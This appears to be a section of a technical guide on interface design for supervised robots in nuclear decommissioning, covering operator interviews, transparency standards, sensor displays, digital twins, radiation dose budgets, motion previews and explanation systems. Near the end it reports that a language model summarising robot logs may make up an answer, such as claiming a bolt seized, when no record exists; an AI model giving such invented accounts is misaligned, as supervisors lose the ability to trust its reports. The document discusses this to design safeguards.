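The scores are fragile. One "must" and three "shoulds" give simulation tests the same 2.25 as physical stops, which three people considered essential and one never mentioned. With only four people, the support team would become mandatory if the operator who did not mention it had rated it even a "could". The scores also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. They recorded one operator as not mentioning force feedback, yet this operator said that when screwing on a nut, "you need to be able to feel that it's going in correctly". Counting that remark as a "must" would raise force feedback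 from 1.50 to 2.25.

The nuclear list also leaves out warnings that explain the cause and effect of a fault, although the results for all 13 participants include them. The four nuclear operators' ratings for such warnings average 2.00, the same as for the support team. One of these operators had come to trust the machine because its diagnostic tools explained its actions. The researchers give the example of a motor that overheats because the operator is gripping too hard. If the warning mentions the grip, the operator knows what to change.

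Three features scored below zero across the whole group. Automatic tool changing got −0.08, because one nuclear operator wanted it and one bomb-disposal operator rejected it. Virtual-reality headsets got −0.46, because two nuclear operators rejected them and the other 11 people gave no rating ((−3 − 3)/13). Experiments are needed to find out whether headsets help. For example, *Evaluating Immersive Teleoperation Interfaces*, by Stedman, Kocer and colleagues, compared virtual reality with a traditional interface, using trained operators at a UKAEA facility.

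Control through a virtual model scored −0.54. One nuclear operator rejected it outright, but the other three wanted a model for planning and for large movements in free space. One of those three already drove a manipulator this way, with a delay of up to 200 milliseconds, but only to approach a target and always with someone ready to press the emergency stop.

The nuclear operators set the same limit on automatic movement. They accepted it for approaching a target and moving between tasks, but wanted full control once the tool touched something. The operator who talked about the nut explained that it might be cross-threaded, especially at the start. This matches the plan for the running example, in which the operator undoes the first bolt by hand.

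One operator trusted the robot's automatic movements because a colleague had written each programmed path, a second person had reviewed it and somebody had released it as safe. A semi-autonomous robot, however, plans a new path that nobody has reviewed. The supervisor can check the path in a preview, but is then the only reviewer and may be in a hurry. A team could ask the support engineer to check the preview as well before movements near the vessel wall.

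The study asked only operators, and only about what made them trust a machine, not what made them work better or more safely. Most of their experience was with teleoperation, so they may have preferred the controls they already knew. *Robot teleoperation design requirements from end users in nuclear facilities*, a 2025 conference paper by Kenan, Giuliani and colleagues, focuses on nuclear users, but its subject is again teleoperation. Two 2026 papers on new control interfaces cite it: *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* and *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*.

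### Who wants an explanation, and when

A robot that chooses its own movements may also have to explain its choices. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 stakeholders about scenarios from safety-critical nuclear work, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with the way people explain things. The public summary of the study is a short passage in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022). The summary does not report the answers, so a team can use it as a model for the walk-through but not to decide whether AI systems should explain decisions the way humans do.

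Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small experiments, with 30 and 38 participants, that partly answer this question. Participants often preferred explanations that named the goal of an action, but for some actions it helped to name the condition that had made the action possible. The researchers in the larger experiment suspected that people might have liked the goal explanations because they were longer and more detailed. A supervisor may prefer a shorter explanation while a load is hanging from the robot's gripper.

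Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish questions about what a robot has done from questions about what it cannot do. After the bolt jams, the supervisor might ask, "Why did you stop instead of trying again?" Before the lift, an inspector might ask, "Why can't you pull the component free now?" and expect the answer to mention the remaining bolts. Asking about a forbidden action is a way to check that the robot will obey a safety rule. The walk-through should collect both kinds of question, since they arise at different times and often from different people.

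Many people will not ask for explanations. Only about half of Hoffman and colleagues' participants always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Several preferred to change the inputs and see what happened, or to ask an engineer they trusted. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. This is consistent with the nuclear operators' wish for engineering understanding, because an operator can get it from a mock-up or a colleague without needing a paragraph of text on the screen.

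*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study of air traffic controllers, found that they clearly need explanations when they have to document a decision, but are less likely to seek one when the AI's advice matches their own plan. If robot supervisors behave the same way, they will be less likely to question a preview that looks right, even if the robot planned it from a scan made before the component shifted. The screen should therefore always show the scan's age.

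### Making the requirements testable

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, breaks transparency down into levels that an assessor can check. A team cannot test a general requirement such as "the robot must be transparent" or put it in a contract. The draft standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) has separate requirements for end users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For each level, the assessor decides whether the robot demonstrably has the required property.

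In the running example, the scale for end users suits the supervisor, who is one. The scale for accident investigators suits the support engineer, who needs much the same evidence as an investigator would when a bolt jams. The requirements below follow the draft's shortened version for robots, and the choices for the two roles are suggestions.

| Level | End users | Needed by the supervisor? | Accident investigators | Needed by the support engineer? |
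|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual of how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Yes | A recording of the robot's surroundings | Yes |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation as the manual | Yes, for rehearsal | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs | Yes |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | Yes, in one or two lines | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions | Yes |
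| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | Yes, but only for planning and rehearsal | The reasons for those decisions | Yes, because the robot plans its own paths |
| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools for visualising the log | Yes, during the job as well as afterwards |

A robot at level 4 for investigators also meets levels 1 to 3, but the levels for end users are not cumulative, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual. Winfield and colleagues recommend explaining why each level was included or left out. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the designers leave out a log of reasons because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

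A supplier's claim that a robot "complies" means very little. Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual is enough to reach that level. The buyer should ask what level the robot reaches for each group and what evidence supports this.

The end-user levels also don't require a live display of what the robot is doing, which the supervisor needs all the time. A robot could meet all four levels while its camera picture was frozen. Radiation protection staff have no scale of their own. The standard can make a team's requirements for manuals, answers and logs more precise, but the team still has to find its other requirements through its walk-throughs. IEEE has since published the final standard, and a contract should use its wording instead of the draft's.

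### The information table for the running example

The table below is a first guess at what the procedure might produce for the bolted component, for the team to correct in its interviews. "Must" means the person cannot safely make the decision without the answer. The many "musts" apply at different times, so the supervisor never needs them all on the screen at once.

| Role | Question | Answer needed | Time allowed | Priority |
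|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Will the next movement clear the wall? | Preview of both arms and the load, the smallest gap, and the age of the scan | Before approval | Must |
| Supervisor | Are the pictures live? | Age of each picture, with a warning if one freezes | Within a second | Must |
| Supervisor | Which way is down? | A vertical marker on every view | Before force feedback comes back on | Must |
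| Supervisor | Why has the robot stopped? | The limit it reached, and on which bolt or joint | A few seconds | Must |
| Supervisor | Which other paths did the robot reject? | An entry in the log, not on the live screen | After the job | Could |
| Support engineer | Has the bolt seized, or has the wrench slipped? | Close view of the bolt head, with torque and wrench angle for this bolt and earlier ones | A few minutes, if the load is stable | Must |
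| Support engineer | Can the robot still get out? | State of joints, cables and tools, and a clear route | Before the last bolt comes out | Must |
| Radiation protection staff | Has the dose rate changed since the first bolt came out? | Readings with time, position and meter range | At once above an agreed level, otherwise minutes | Must |
| Radiation protection staff | May people approach the closed container? | Dose rate at its surface and contamination results | Before anyone enters | Must |
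| Plant staff | May neighbouring work start? | Whether the load is secure, and when the robot will next move | Before that work starts | Must |
| Owner of the safety case | May anyone raise the force limit? | The present limit, the reason for it, and the full record of the stop | Hours, with the robot in a safe state | Must |
| Owner of the safety case | Does the robot still match the assessment? | Software version, settings and changes since approval | Before the job | Must |
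| Owner of the safety case | How often did the supervisor step in? | Number of interventions, with reasons | After the job | Should |

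## Showing the state of the robot and its surroundings

Most answers in the information table come from sensors, and a sensor often measures something slightly different from what the person wants to know. For example, a motor reading may show that the wrench has turned half a revolution when the bolt has not moved. Designers need to know what a sensor measures and what could make it wrong before they choose where to put its value on the screen.

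### The status signals

An encoder in each of the arm's joints measures its angle. Software combines the angles with the lengths of the arm's sections to calculate where the gripper is. This calculation does not account for bending in the arm or play in the gears. On an arm two metres long, an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder puts the gripper 3.5 mm from its calculated position.

The screen should show this measured position next to the commanded one. If the gap between them keeps growing, the arm is lagging or something is blocking it, and the supervisor has to decide whether to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives similar advice for control rooms in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which recommend showing the actual status of equipment where the task requires it and labelling each value as actual or demanded. At Three Mile Island in 1979,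 operators thought a relief valve had closed because a lamp had gone out, but the lamp showed only the command to close. The interface in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* draws both positions on the camera picture, with a red dot for the operator's finger, which sets the commanded position, and a circle for the end of the arm.

Software can estimate the load on a joint from the motor current, but that figure includes friction and the weight of the arm. A force sensor at the wrist measures contact more directly, though it can't detect the elbow touching the wall. It will also read wrongly for the rest of the job if someone zeroes it while the tool is pressing on something. The supervisor uses the wrist force to decide whether to keep turning a bolt. The support engineer compares the wrist force with the joint loads to find out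 which part of the arm is touching something.

A switch in the tool holder can confirm which tool the robot is carrying. The spacing of the gripper's fingers and the weight at the wrist indicate whether it has picked anything up, but the weight may also be right when the gripper is holding a component by its edge. The software also subtracts the expected weight from the force reading, so if someone enters a load 5 kg too light, the screen will show about 49 newtons of contact force that doesn't exist. The supervisor needs to check the grip and the weight before the last bolt comes out.

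The displayed battery charge is an estimate. Voltage drops when the motors work hard and recovers when they rest, so a reading taken at rest can overstate the remaining charge. A worn connector can cause a similar voltage drop in a robot powered by cable. Operators need this information to decide whether to start a step that the robot can't safely leave half done.

The control station measures the communication link by sending numbered messages that the robot returns, which gives the round-trip delay and the share of messages lost. A one-minute average can hide a two-second gap. The touchscreen interface also displays the video's frame rate, but video running smoothly at 30 frames a second may still be two seconds old. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) suggests a running date and time as a sign that a computer display is working.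 For a robot, the time has to come from the remote camera, because a clock in the control room will keep running after the cable breaks. The supervisor uses the delay to decide whether the arm may move and how fast.

The control mode shown on the screen should come from the robot's own controller. If the screen instead repeats the last button the supervisor pressed, it will show "manual" even when the robot has rejected the change. If there are several control desks, the screen should also name the person in control and show a handover as incomplete until the new operator accepts it. Otherwise two people may each believe that the other is holding the load. The supervisor also needs to know, before touching the controls, whether letting go of the joystick will stop the arm.

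Radiation protection staff use the local dose rate to decide who may go near the work. The support engineer needs the accumulated dose, which *Real-Time Avoidance of Ionising Radiation Using Layered Costmaps for Mobile Robots* describes as a primary indicator of the health of electronic components. Both readings depend on where the meter is, and in the running example it is on the camera robot. Near a small source, the dose rate falls with the square of the distance, so if the meter is one metre from the source and the work robot's wrist is half a metre from it, the wrist receives four times the displayed dose rate. A robot can also shield its own meter. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a detector on the head of a four-legged robot, where the shielding varies with the direction the robot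 faces. The work robot should therefore carry its own dosimeters, close to its most sensitive electronics.

### Building and checking the digital twin

Robots are easier to model in a digital twin than their surroundings, because manufacturers have drawings of the robots and encoders supply new joint angles many times a second. The model of the surroundings usually comes from a scan. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* used a twin of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in Austria that the researchers had built from video and point clouds, which are sets of measured points on surfaces.

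When a loose object moves in reality, it also has to move in the digital twin. *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (Shim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Images taken from all around each object were turned into a realistic picture and a surface mesh. A printed marker was then fixed to the real object, and the software moved the virtual object to match the marker.

Their processing also filled holes in the mesh. This gives a cleaner picture, but a filled hole is a guess about a surface that no camera recorded. A filled hole behind the bolted component, for example, could hide a bracket. The twin should leave such areas blank or hatch them.

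A twin also leaves out anything that nobody has modelled. If a bolt drops, the twin will show a clear floor until the next scan. *RoboTwin* (2025), a system for remote surgery, includes a way to detect and display foreign objects as well as known ones. It runs a twin at each end to reduce network traffic, and the surgeon works with the local copy. In a nuclear facility, a local copy could keep moving smoothly after the link failed, so smooth motion does not prove that the data are current.

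To measure the twin's error, the team can move the tool tip to surveyed points and compare each point's surveyed position with its position in the twin. Suppose five checks give differences of 6, 9, 11, 8 and 14 mm. The average is 9.6 mm, but the clearance has to allow for at least 14 mm, since the arm may be working where the error is largest. The 20 mm allowance in the stopping-distance calculation leaves another 6 mm for places the team didn't check. The team should not use the same points to align the twin and to check it, because alignment makes the error small at those points.

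The age of a value is the time since the sensor took the measurement, not the time since the data reached the screen, so the clocks at both ends have to agree. Values within a digital twin differ in age. The joint angles may be 0.2 seconds old, the component's position two minutes old and the wall data three hours old.

The software should mark a recorded position as out of date after any event that could have changed it, as well as after a fixed time. A wall scanned three hours ago has probably not moved, but a component that hung from four bolts when it was scanned two minutes ago may have sagged if two of them have since been removed. A label such as "two bolts removed since scan" is more useful to the supervisor than the scan's age alone.

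### Measured, estimated and out-of-date values

The NRC advises designers to distinguish direct sensor readings from values that software has calculated or a person has entered. It also recommends marking values that have failed an accuracy check and those the system couldn't check.

Its example of a water tank shows why. Suppose sensors measure the water level and the outflow, and software calculates the inflow from the two. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the screen shows a rising level and enough inflow to explain it, so the readings look sensible. With a separate sensor on the inlet pipe, the operator would see the level rising while inflow and outflow were equal, and would know something was wrong.

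The work robot has the same problem if its software calculates the bolt's rotation from the wrench motor. When the wrench slips, the screen still shows the bolt turning. A camera that tracks a mark on the bolt head measures the rotation independently, and the screen should show both angles side by side.

The NRC recounts an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which 44 students ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to tell faulty sensors from faults in the process. Students with a graphic display and the full set of sensors did best. Those with the same display and fewer sensors did worst, and three of the four groups got fewer than half of their diagnoses right. In another experiment, one failed sensor out of 35 distorted a graphic display so badly that it became extremely hard to interpret. A twin is vulnerable in the same way. If the shoulder encoder fails, the whole arm from shoulder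 to gripper appears in the wrong place.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the simulated plants were simple. The NRC also describes a test of two nuclear plant crews in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The crews noticed missing or false readings in most but not all scenarios, typically after someone pointed out a suspicious value and the crew compared it with others. They trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. Although only two crews were tested, this result is some reason to remove a value known to be false from the screen.

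An out-of-date value may still be useful. The last known position of a load helps the support engineer plan a recovery, provided the screen shows it in grey with a timestamp beside it. The twin could use solid outlines for measured positions, dashed outlines for estimates and grey for anything out of date.

### Cameras, virtual views and force

A camera doesn't depend on a model, so it can show the dropped bolt that the twin leaves out. Fixed cameras also keep the same orientation throughout the job, and the nuclear operators in the interview study rated them essential. Their main weakness is that an arm or a load can block the view. Engineers can check for this before installing anything. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a simulation environment for nuclear plants, proposes using a twin to identify poor camera placement, as well as overshoot and jitter in the robot's movements.

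A moving camera can look behind an obstruction, but someone has to steer it, and it can jam, as JET's camera arm did in 1998. Nuclear Engineering International reports that engineers adapting Quince, a tracked robot, for Fukushima replaced a pan-and-tilt camera with one that had no moving parts. These cases show the risks of a moving camera, but neither includes a measurement of how much the extra views help.

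The twin can provide extra views without another machine. Shim and colleagues asked 14 people to lift a box with two robotic hands, using grips on the far side that they couldn't see. One version let users choose a virtual viewpoint, and another made the box transparent near the robot's fingertips. The highest success rate, 82.1%, came from combining the transparent box with arrows showing the force at each finger. But the box was a known object with a tracking marker, and a damaged component in a reactor may be unknown and unmarked. The robot also paused while users chose a viewpoint, and they couldn't change it afterwards, which would be a serious limitation if the load shifted.

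Force feedback through the hands lets an operator feel a thread binding without looking away from the bolt. Where this isn't available, the screen can show force instead. Shim and colleagues tested this with 15 people, who used robotic hands to move a paper cup without creasing or dropping it. They succeeded in 7 of 45 attempts with no force display and in 16 with force arrows.

The arrows reduced the number of creased cups from 20 to 6, but the number of dropped cups rose from 18 to 23. Participants may have gripped too gently once they could see the force. With a heavy component, less damage from gripping wouldn't justify more drops, so the screen should show the minimum grip force as well as the maximum. The experiment didn't include force feedback through the hands, so it doesn't support removing that feedback from a system like Mascot.

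The robot can also control the force itself. In the touchscreen study, 20 people in Bristol steered an arm in Genoa along a surface while the robot regulated the pressure. Their median time was 2.50 minutes with the touchscreen and 5.38 minutes with a joystick. The camera picture was the same both times, so the gain came from the controls rather than better information. The comparison doesn't show how much the automatic pressure control helped.

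In the running example, a twin with an error of 14 mm can't guide the wrench onto a bolt, so the operator has to rely on the close-up camera and the force readings for that.

### The dose budget

Radiation damages electronics gradually, so the team has to withdraw the robot before it fails. Engineers state the tolerance of electronics in grays (Gy), which measure the energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Sieverts adjust this measure for harm to people. For gamma rays, a dose has roughly the same value in both units, so a dose budget in sieverts is good enough here.

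If the electronics tolerate 50 Sv and the dose rate is 5 Sv an hour, the nominal life is 10 hours. This dose rate is plausible, since *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) gives rates of many sieverts an hour for some spent-fuel, reprocessing and accident sites. But the robot can't work for the full 10 hours. The latest time to turn back, counted from the start of work, is:

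*working time = (tolerance − dose already received − margin) / dose rate − withdrawal time*

Suppose the work robot has received 8 Sv on earlier jobs and on the way in. The team keeps a margin of 10 Sv and allows an hour, at the same dose rate, for the robot to put down its load and leave.

| | Dose | Time at 5 Sv/h |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of the electronics | 50 Sv | 10 h |
| Already received | −8 Sv | −1 h 36 min |
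| Margin | −10 Sv | −2 h |
| Withdrawal | −5 Sv | −1 h |
| Left for work | 27 Sv | 5 h 24 min |

If work starts at 09:00, the robot has to turn back by 14:24. If the old component comes away from the wall at 11:00 and the dose rate doubles, the robot has already received 18 Sv, and the formula gives (50 − 18 − 10)/10 − 1 = 1.2 hours. The robot now has to turn back by 12:12, more than two hours earlier, because it will receive radiation twice as fast both while working and on the way out. The software should recalculate this deadline continuously from the robot's dosimeters.

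The result depends heavily on the 50 Sv figure. In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), the roboticist Barry Lennox says that electric systems typically withstood about that much in his team's tests, but tolerance varied with the device and with when and where it was made. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency also estimated about 50 Sv for processors and camera sensors, but set lower management levels of 20 and 30 Sv for machines. With a limit of 20 Sv and no further margin, the robot in the example could work for 1 hour 24 minutes.

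Some components last longer. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* cites a test in which the power circuits of a small computer, the UP Core, began malfunctioning after about 111 Gy. In *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling*, researchers irradiated a whole KUKA arm. The first part to fail was an optical encoder, which measures position, after 164.55 Gy. Spot absorbed 413 rem (4.13 Sv) without failing, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics, and The Robot Report's *Spot goes to work on the decommissioning team at Fukushima plant* says that testers later tripled the dose. This shows that Spot can survive about two and a half hours at 5 Sv an hour, but doesn't show whether it would survive ten hours.

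Some parts may have no radiation tolerance figure. *Irradiation Test Progress for the ITER Maintenance Robot*, by Noguchi, Anzai and colleagues, lists "no data" for the six-axis force sensor in its table of components. The researchers expected a gamma field of about 500 Gy an hour inside ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. A robot with a tolerance of 50 Gy would last six minutes there.

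The team can't wait for signs of radiation damage either, because some parts fail without warning. Vanderbilt School of Engineering's *After Fukushima, Vanderbilt researchers study radiation's effects on robots* (2014) describes tests on three kinds of range finder. The infrared one became unreliable and the sonar one varied before it failed, but the laser one gave normal readings until it failed at a low dose. The dose budget should therefore use the lowest tolerance among the parts the robot needs to get out, based on tests of the same model and, if possible, the same production batch. A robot that stays too long may also stop others from working. Lennox, who drove the Lyra robot through a 100-metre tunnel at Dounreay in Scotland, knew that it could block the tunnel for years if it got stuck.

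### What goes on the main display

These values would not all fit legibly on one screen. The NRC's display guidelines recommend filling no more than half of a screen, and generally no more than a quarter if it consists largely of text and numbers. People should be able to see the overall status without opening other pages. Numbers that they must read reliably should change no more than once a second, but values that show only a trend can change two to five times a second. The guidelines are criteria for reviewing control rooms, not legal requirements, and a team has to test whether they suit its robot.

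The following layout is a starting point for the running example.

| Signal | Main display | One step away | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Commanded and measured positions, smallest gap | Joint angles | Every encoder reading |
| Force | Wrist force beside its limits | Joint loads, motor currents and temperatures | Raw sensor signals |
| Tool and load | Tool fitted, load secure or not confirmed | Finger spacing, measured weight | Tool changes |
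| Power | Enough to finish and withdraw, or not | Voltage, current, battery charge | Full power history |
| Link | Age of each picture, command delay | Lost messages, frame rate | Every message time |
| Control | Mode and name of the person in control | Other connected desks | Every handover |
| Radiation | Dose rate and latest time to turn back | Accumulated dose for each robot, meter range | Readings with time and position |
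| Twin | Age and error near the robot, changes since the scan | Results of position checks | Earlier scans |

The main display can change with each step. During the approach, the smallest gap should get the most space. During unbolting, the force, wrench angle and bolt angle should appear next to the close-up picture. The control mode and the age of the pictures should stay in the same place so the supervisor doesn't have to look for them. If the supervisor has opened a detailed page, a sound or visible cue should alert them to any important change on the main display.

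Simplifying a value can also remove information that someone else needs. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* converts the gamma dose rate into a number from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. That number could help a driver choose a route, but the curve flattens at the top, so doubling an already high dose rate would hardly change it. Radiation protection staff need the dose rate itself, on their own screen, with the time and place of the reading.

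## Showing what the robot will do next and why

Before approving the work robot's next movement, the supervisor has to see a preview of it and know what the approval depends on. The readings on the supervisor's screen can all be correct even when that movement would drive the robot's elbow into the vessel wall. When the robot does something unexpected, the team also needs to know why.

### Ways to show a planned movement

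In *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020), operators clicked a button to watch an animated preview of the movement the robot suggested. The software sent the movement to the robot only if the operator approved it, and the operator could go back to driving the gripper at any time. The operators had never seen the suggested movements before, just as a supervisor won't have seen the new paths a robot plans.

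The robot in that experiment planned its gripper positions using the same perception software that supplied the object positions on the screen. This is a weakness of previews in general. If the software places the component 14 mm too far to the left, the preview will show the gripper closing around it, but the real gripper will be 14 mm out. Drawing the planned path over the live camera picture helps, because the camera shows where the component really is.

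For a longer job, the supervisor can step through a list of tasks. *A low-cost mockup to simulate robotic laser cutting in nuclear decommissioning* (2026) mentions a remote dismantling system for nuclear power plants in which the operator defines the sequence of tasks. But even if "lift, carry, lower" is the right order, the path for "carry" may run through a cable. The supervisor should therefore approve the order at the start and each movement just before it begins. Some movements can't be previewed any earlier because, for example, nobody can scan the mounting surface until the old component is off.

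The interviewer in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023), the study of 13 remote operators, also asked about waypoint markers and "no-go zones". Waypoint markers show how far the task has progressed. One nuclear operator said that with a long delay they would send the arm to pre-programmed points one at a time, and markers would suit this. The markers show where the gripper will pass but not where the elbow will, so the supervisor still needs a preview when the arm is near the wall.

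An operator can see a no-go zone on the screen, hear a warning or feel resistance through the controls. Drawing a zone on the screen doesn't keep the robot out of it, so a runtime monitor has to enforce the boundary. The screen should take the boundary directly from that monitor, so that the operator sees the same limits that are being enforced.

The supervisor also needs to know what will end the current step. Rather than just "Undo bolt 3", which is too vague, it would be better to state that the step ends when the mark on the bolt head has made 12 turns and the wrist force has dropped below 10 newtons, and that it fails if the torque reaches its limit or 90 seconds pass. The condition counts turns of the bolt head rather than the wrench motor because, if the wrench slipped, the motor could complete 12 turns without undoing the bolt.

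| Display | What the supervisor approves | What should cancel the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | One path for both arms and the load, with a maximum speed | A different starting position, a change in the scene, or departure from the path |
| List of steps | The order of the steps, but not the movements within them | A step that ends in any way other than the planned one |
| Waypoints | The points the gripper passes and where it pauses | A point the robot cannot reach |
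| Forbidden zone | A boundary for the whole job | A new obstacle, or a position error larger than the zone's margin |
| End condition | What counts as success and as failure | A fault in the sensor that tests the condition |

### If the scene changes after approval

Suppose the preview shows a smallest gap of 50 mm, and the supervisor approves the movement at 20 mm/s. With the delays, braking and 20 mm error allowance used earlier, that speed requires 45.8 mm of clearance. Before the robot starts, the component sags 15 mm towards the path. The gap is now 35 mm, so the approved movement is no longer safe. The same path would still work at 10 mm/s, which requires only 32.7 mm, but the software should cancel the approval rather than slow the robot down and carry on without telling anyone. The supervisor may want to know why the component moved before allowing any further movement.

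*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes software that previews every motion and, after approval, replays exactly that motion without planning it again. If the robot departs from it by more than a stated tolerance, the software stops the robot and reports the measured state instead of trying to correct the movement. The robot follows its path closely in free space, so a departure almost always means that it has touched something.

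In Auriga, an AI model gives approval, and the simulation pauses while the model inspects the preview. Conditions in a real reactor vessel can change during that time, so a team that adopts the rule also needs to check, immediately before the robot moves, that it is still at its starting position and that the scan is still current. The team also has to choose the tolerance carefully. With a gap of 50 mm and a required clearance of 45.8 mm, the arm can stray only 4.2 mm. On a two-metre arm, a tracking error of 0.12 degrees at the shoulder would use up that margin, so the robot might stop repeatedly for no good reason. Slowing the robot down would be the easier solution.

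Some robots plan a new path when they meet an obstacle. This is acceptable in supervised autonomy if the new path stays within the agreed limits, but the screen should show what changed. Participants in the online study in *REX* (2024) considered explanations essential when a robot repaired a failure by choosing new actions without the user's knowledge.

### An architecture that keeps the reasons

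A robot can give the reason for a change of plan only if its software has kept it. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that does this, built around a *belief-desire-intention* agent. The agent's beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The design works as follows:

1. Software turns raw sensor readings into logical statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", which become the agent's beliefs.
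2. The agent uses its beliefs to choose from a set of plans that people wrote in advance for the mission.
3. It follows the chosen plan, sending instructions to the motors, until new information triggers a different plan.
4. A second component, the *explainer*, stores the sensor readings, the beliefs that came from them, and which plan each event triggered.
5. When someone asks a question, the explainer builds an answer from these records. The answer can be shorter in an emergency, and its detail can depend on who is asking.

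The agent and the explainer together form the "Central Executive", and all the system's information goes through it. Other components may exchange data directly only if the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time. Otherwise, part of the robot could act on information that the explainer never received. The system uses machine learning only for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in a picture.

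The worked example is a wheeled rover in a store for low-level radioactive waste. It patrols a set of waypoints and takes radiation readings to check that the steel drums are intact, while keeping a set distance from them. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the agent interprets its sensor data as an obstacle, skips B and goes to Waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the explainer can report that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the supposed obstacle.

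The explanation is based on the agent's interpretation of the scene, which may be wrong. If the agent mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the explanation would accurately describe a wrong decision, and the operator could discover the mistake only by looking at the picture.

In the other example, an inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X. The rover has never tried to, so the explainer has no record to consult. Instead, it gives the agent the instruction as a "dry run", in which the agent works through its reasoning without moving the rover. The plan fails, and the explainer reports that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Engineers could ask the agent such questions in a simulation before connecting it to a robot.

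A dry run checks the rule against the agent's map, so if someone has moved the drum since the last survey, the agent may refuse a safe waypoint and accept a dangerous one. Each question also tests only one case, so dry runs can't replace the mathematical checks on the agent's decisions that the design allows.

The paper, dated 20 October 2022, proposes a design and leaves building and demonstrating it to future work. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) built a related piece in software, though for a household robot. Their programs, described in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, decide when the robot should explain an action and pick out the conditions behind it.

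For the work robot, the beliefs might include "torque on bolt 3 is above the limit", and the triggered plan might be "stop turning and keep hold of the component". These would tell the supervisor why the robot stopped. They wouldn't explain why the left elbow took a particular route round a bracket, because a path planner chooses that route from thousands of possible ones, and no written plan contains the reason. A preview is more useful for movements like this.

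### From prepared answers to language models

Some years earlier, operators of underwater vehicles could question their robots through MIRIAM, a chat window next to a map of the vehicle's predicted path (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018, *Explain Yourself*). An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing, and the researchers turned this account into a decision tree. MIRIAM compared the tree with the mission's status and history to find possible reasons for the vehicle's actions and the probability of each.

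In one exchange, the user asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM answers with medium confidence that it is either going to take a GPS fix or moving to the mission's safe depth of 5 metres. When the user asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. "High" meant a probability above 80%, and "low" meant one below 40%. MIRIAM could also answer "why not" questions, for instance by explaining that the vehicle wasn't allowed to take a GPS fix on its way to a certain point. Some users said informally that wording that expresses confidence levels might make them trust the reports less, and the researchers thought this could make the wording unsuitable for high-risk work.

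This method works with any control software because it doesn't use the software's internal workings. That also means MIRIAM's answers were what an expert would conclude from watching the vehicle, which may differ from what its software had computed. After a software update, the tree could still produce the old explanations. The explainer that Luckcuck and colleagues propose would instead take its answers from the agent's own records.

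The ORCA Hub, a British research programme on offshore robots, planned to build on MIRIAM. *The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions the programme's robots should answer: why they did something, what they are doing, what they sense, and what would happen if they did something else. The paper specifies that a robot asked what it is doing should report what the system is actually doing, "not what it thinks it's doing".

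Researchers have since replaced fixed answer templates with language models that search the robot's logs. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) reviews one design in which a language model retrieves relevant entries from a database of the execution log and summarises them. Users can phrase their questions freely, but the model may make up an answer if the log lacks the information. For example, if nobody recorded the wrench angle when the work robot stopped, the model might still answer that the bolt had seized, since bolts often do. The screen should show the log entries beside the answer, and the software should tell the user when it finds no relevant record.

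### When people want an explanation

People mostly want explanations when a robot surprises them or fails. Wang and colleagues asked students and academics about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30. In terms of probability, the fitted model implies that about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation, rising to 71% at the next point and 89% at the middle of the scale. These figures are rough because they rest on 120 answers from only 33 people.

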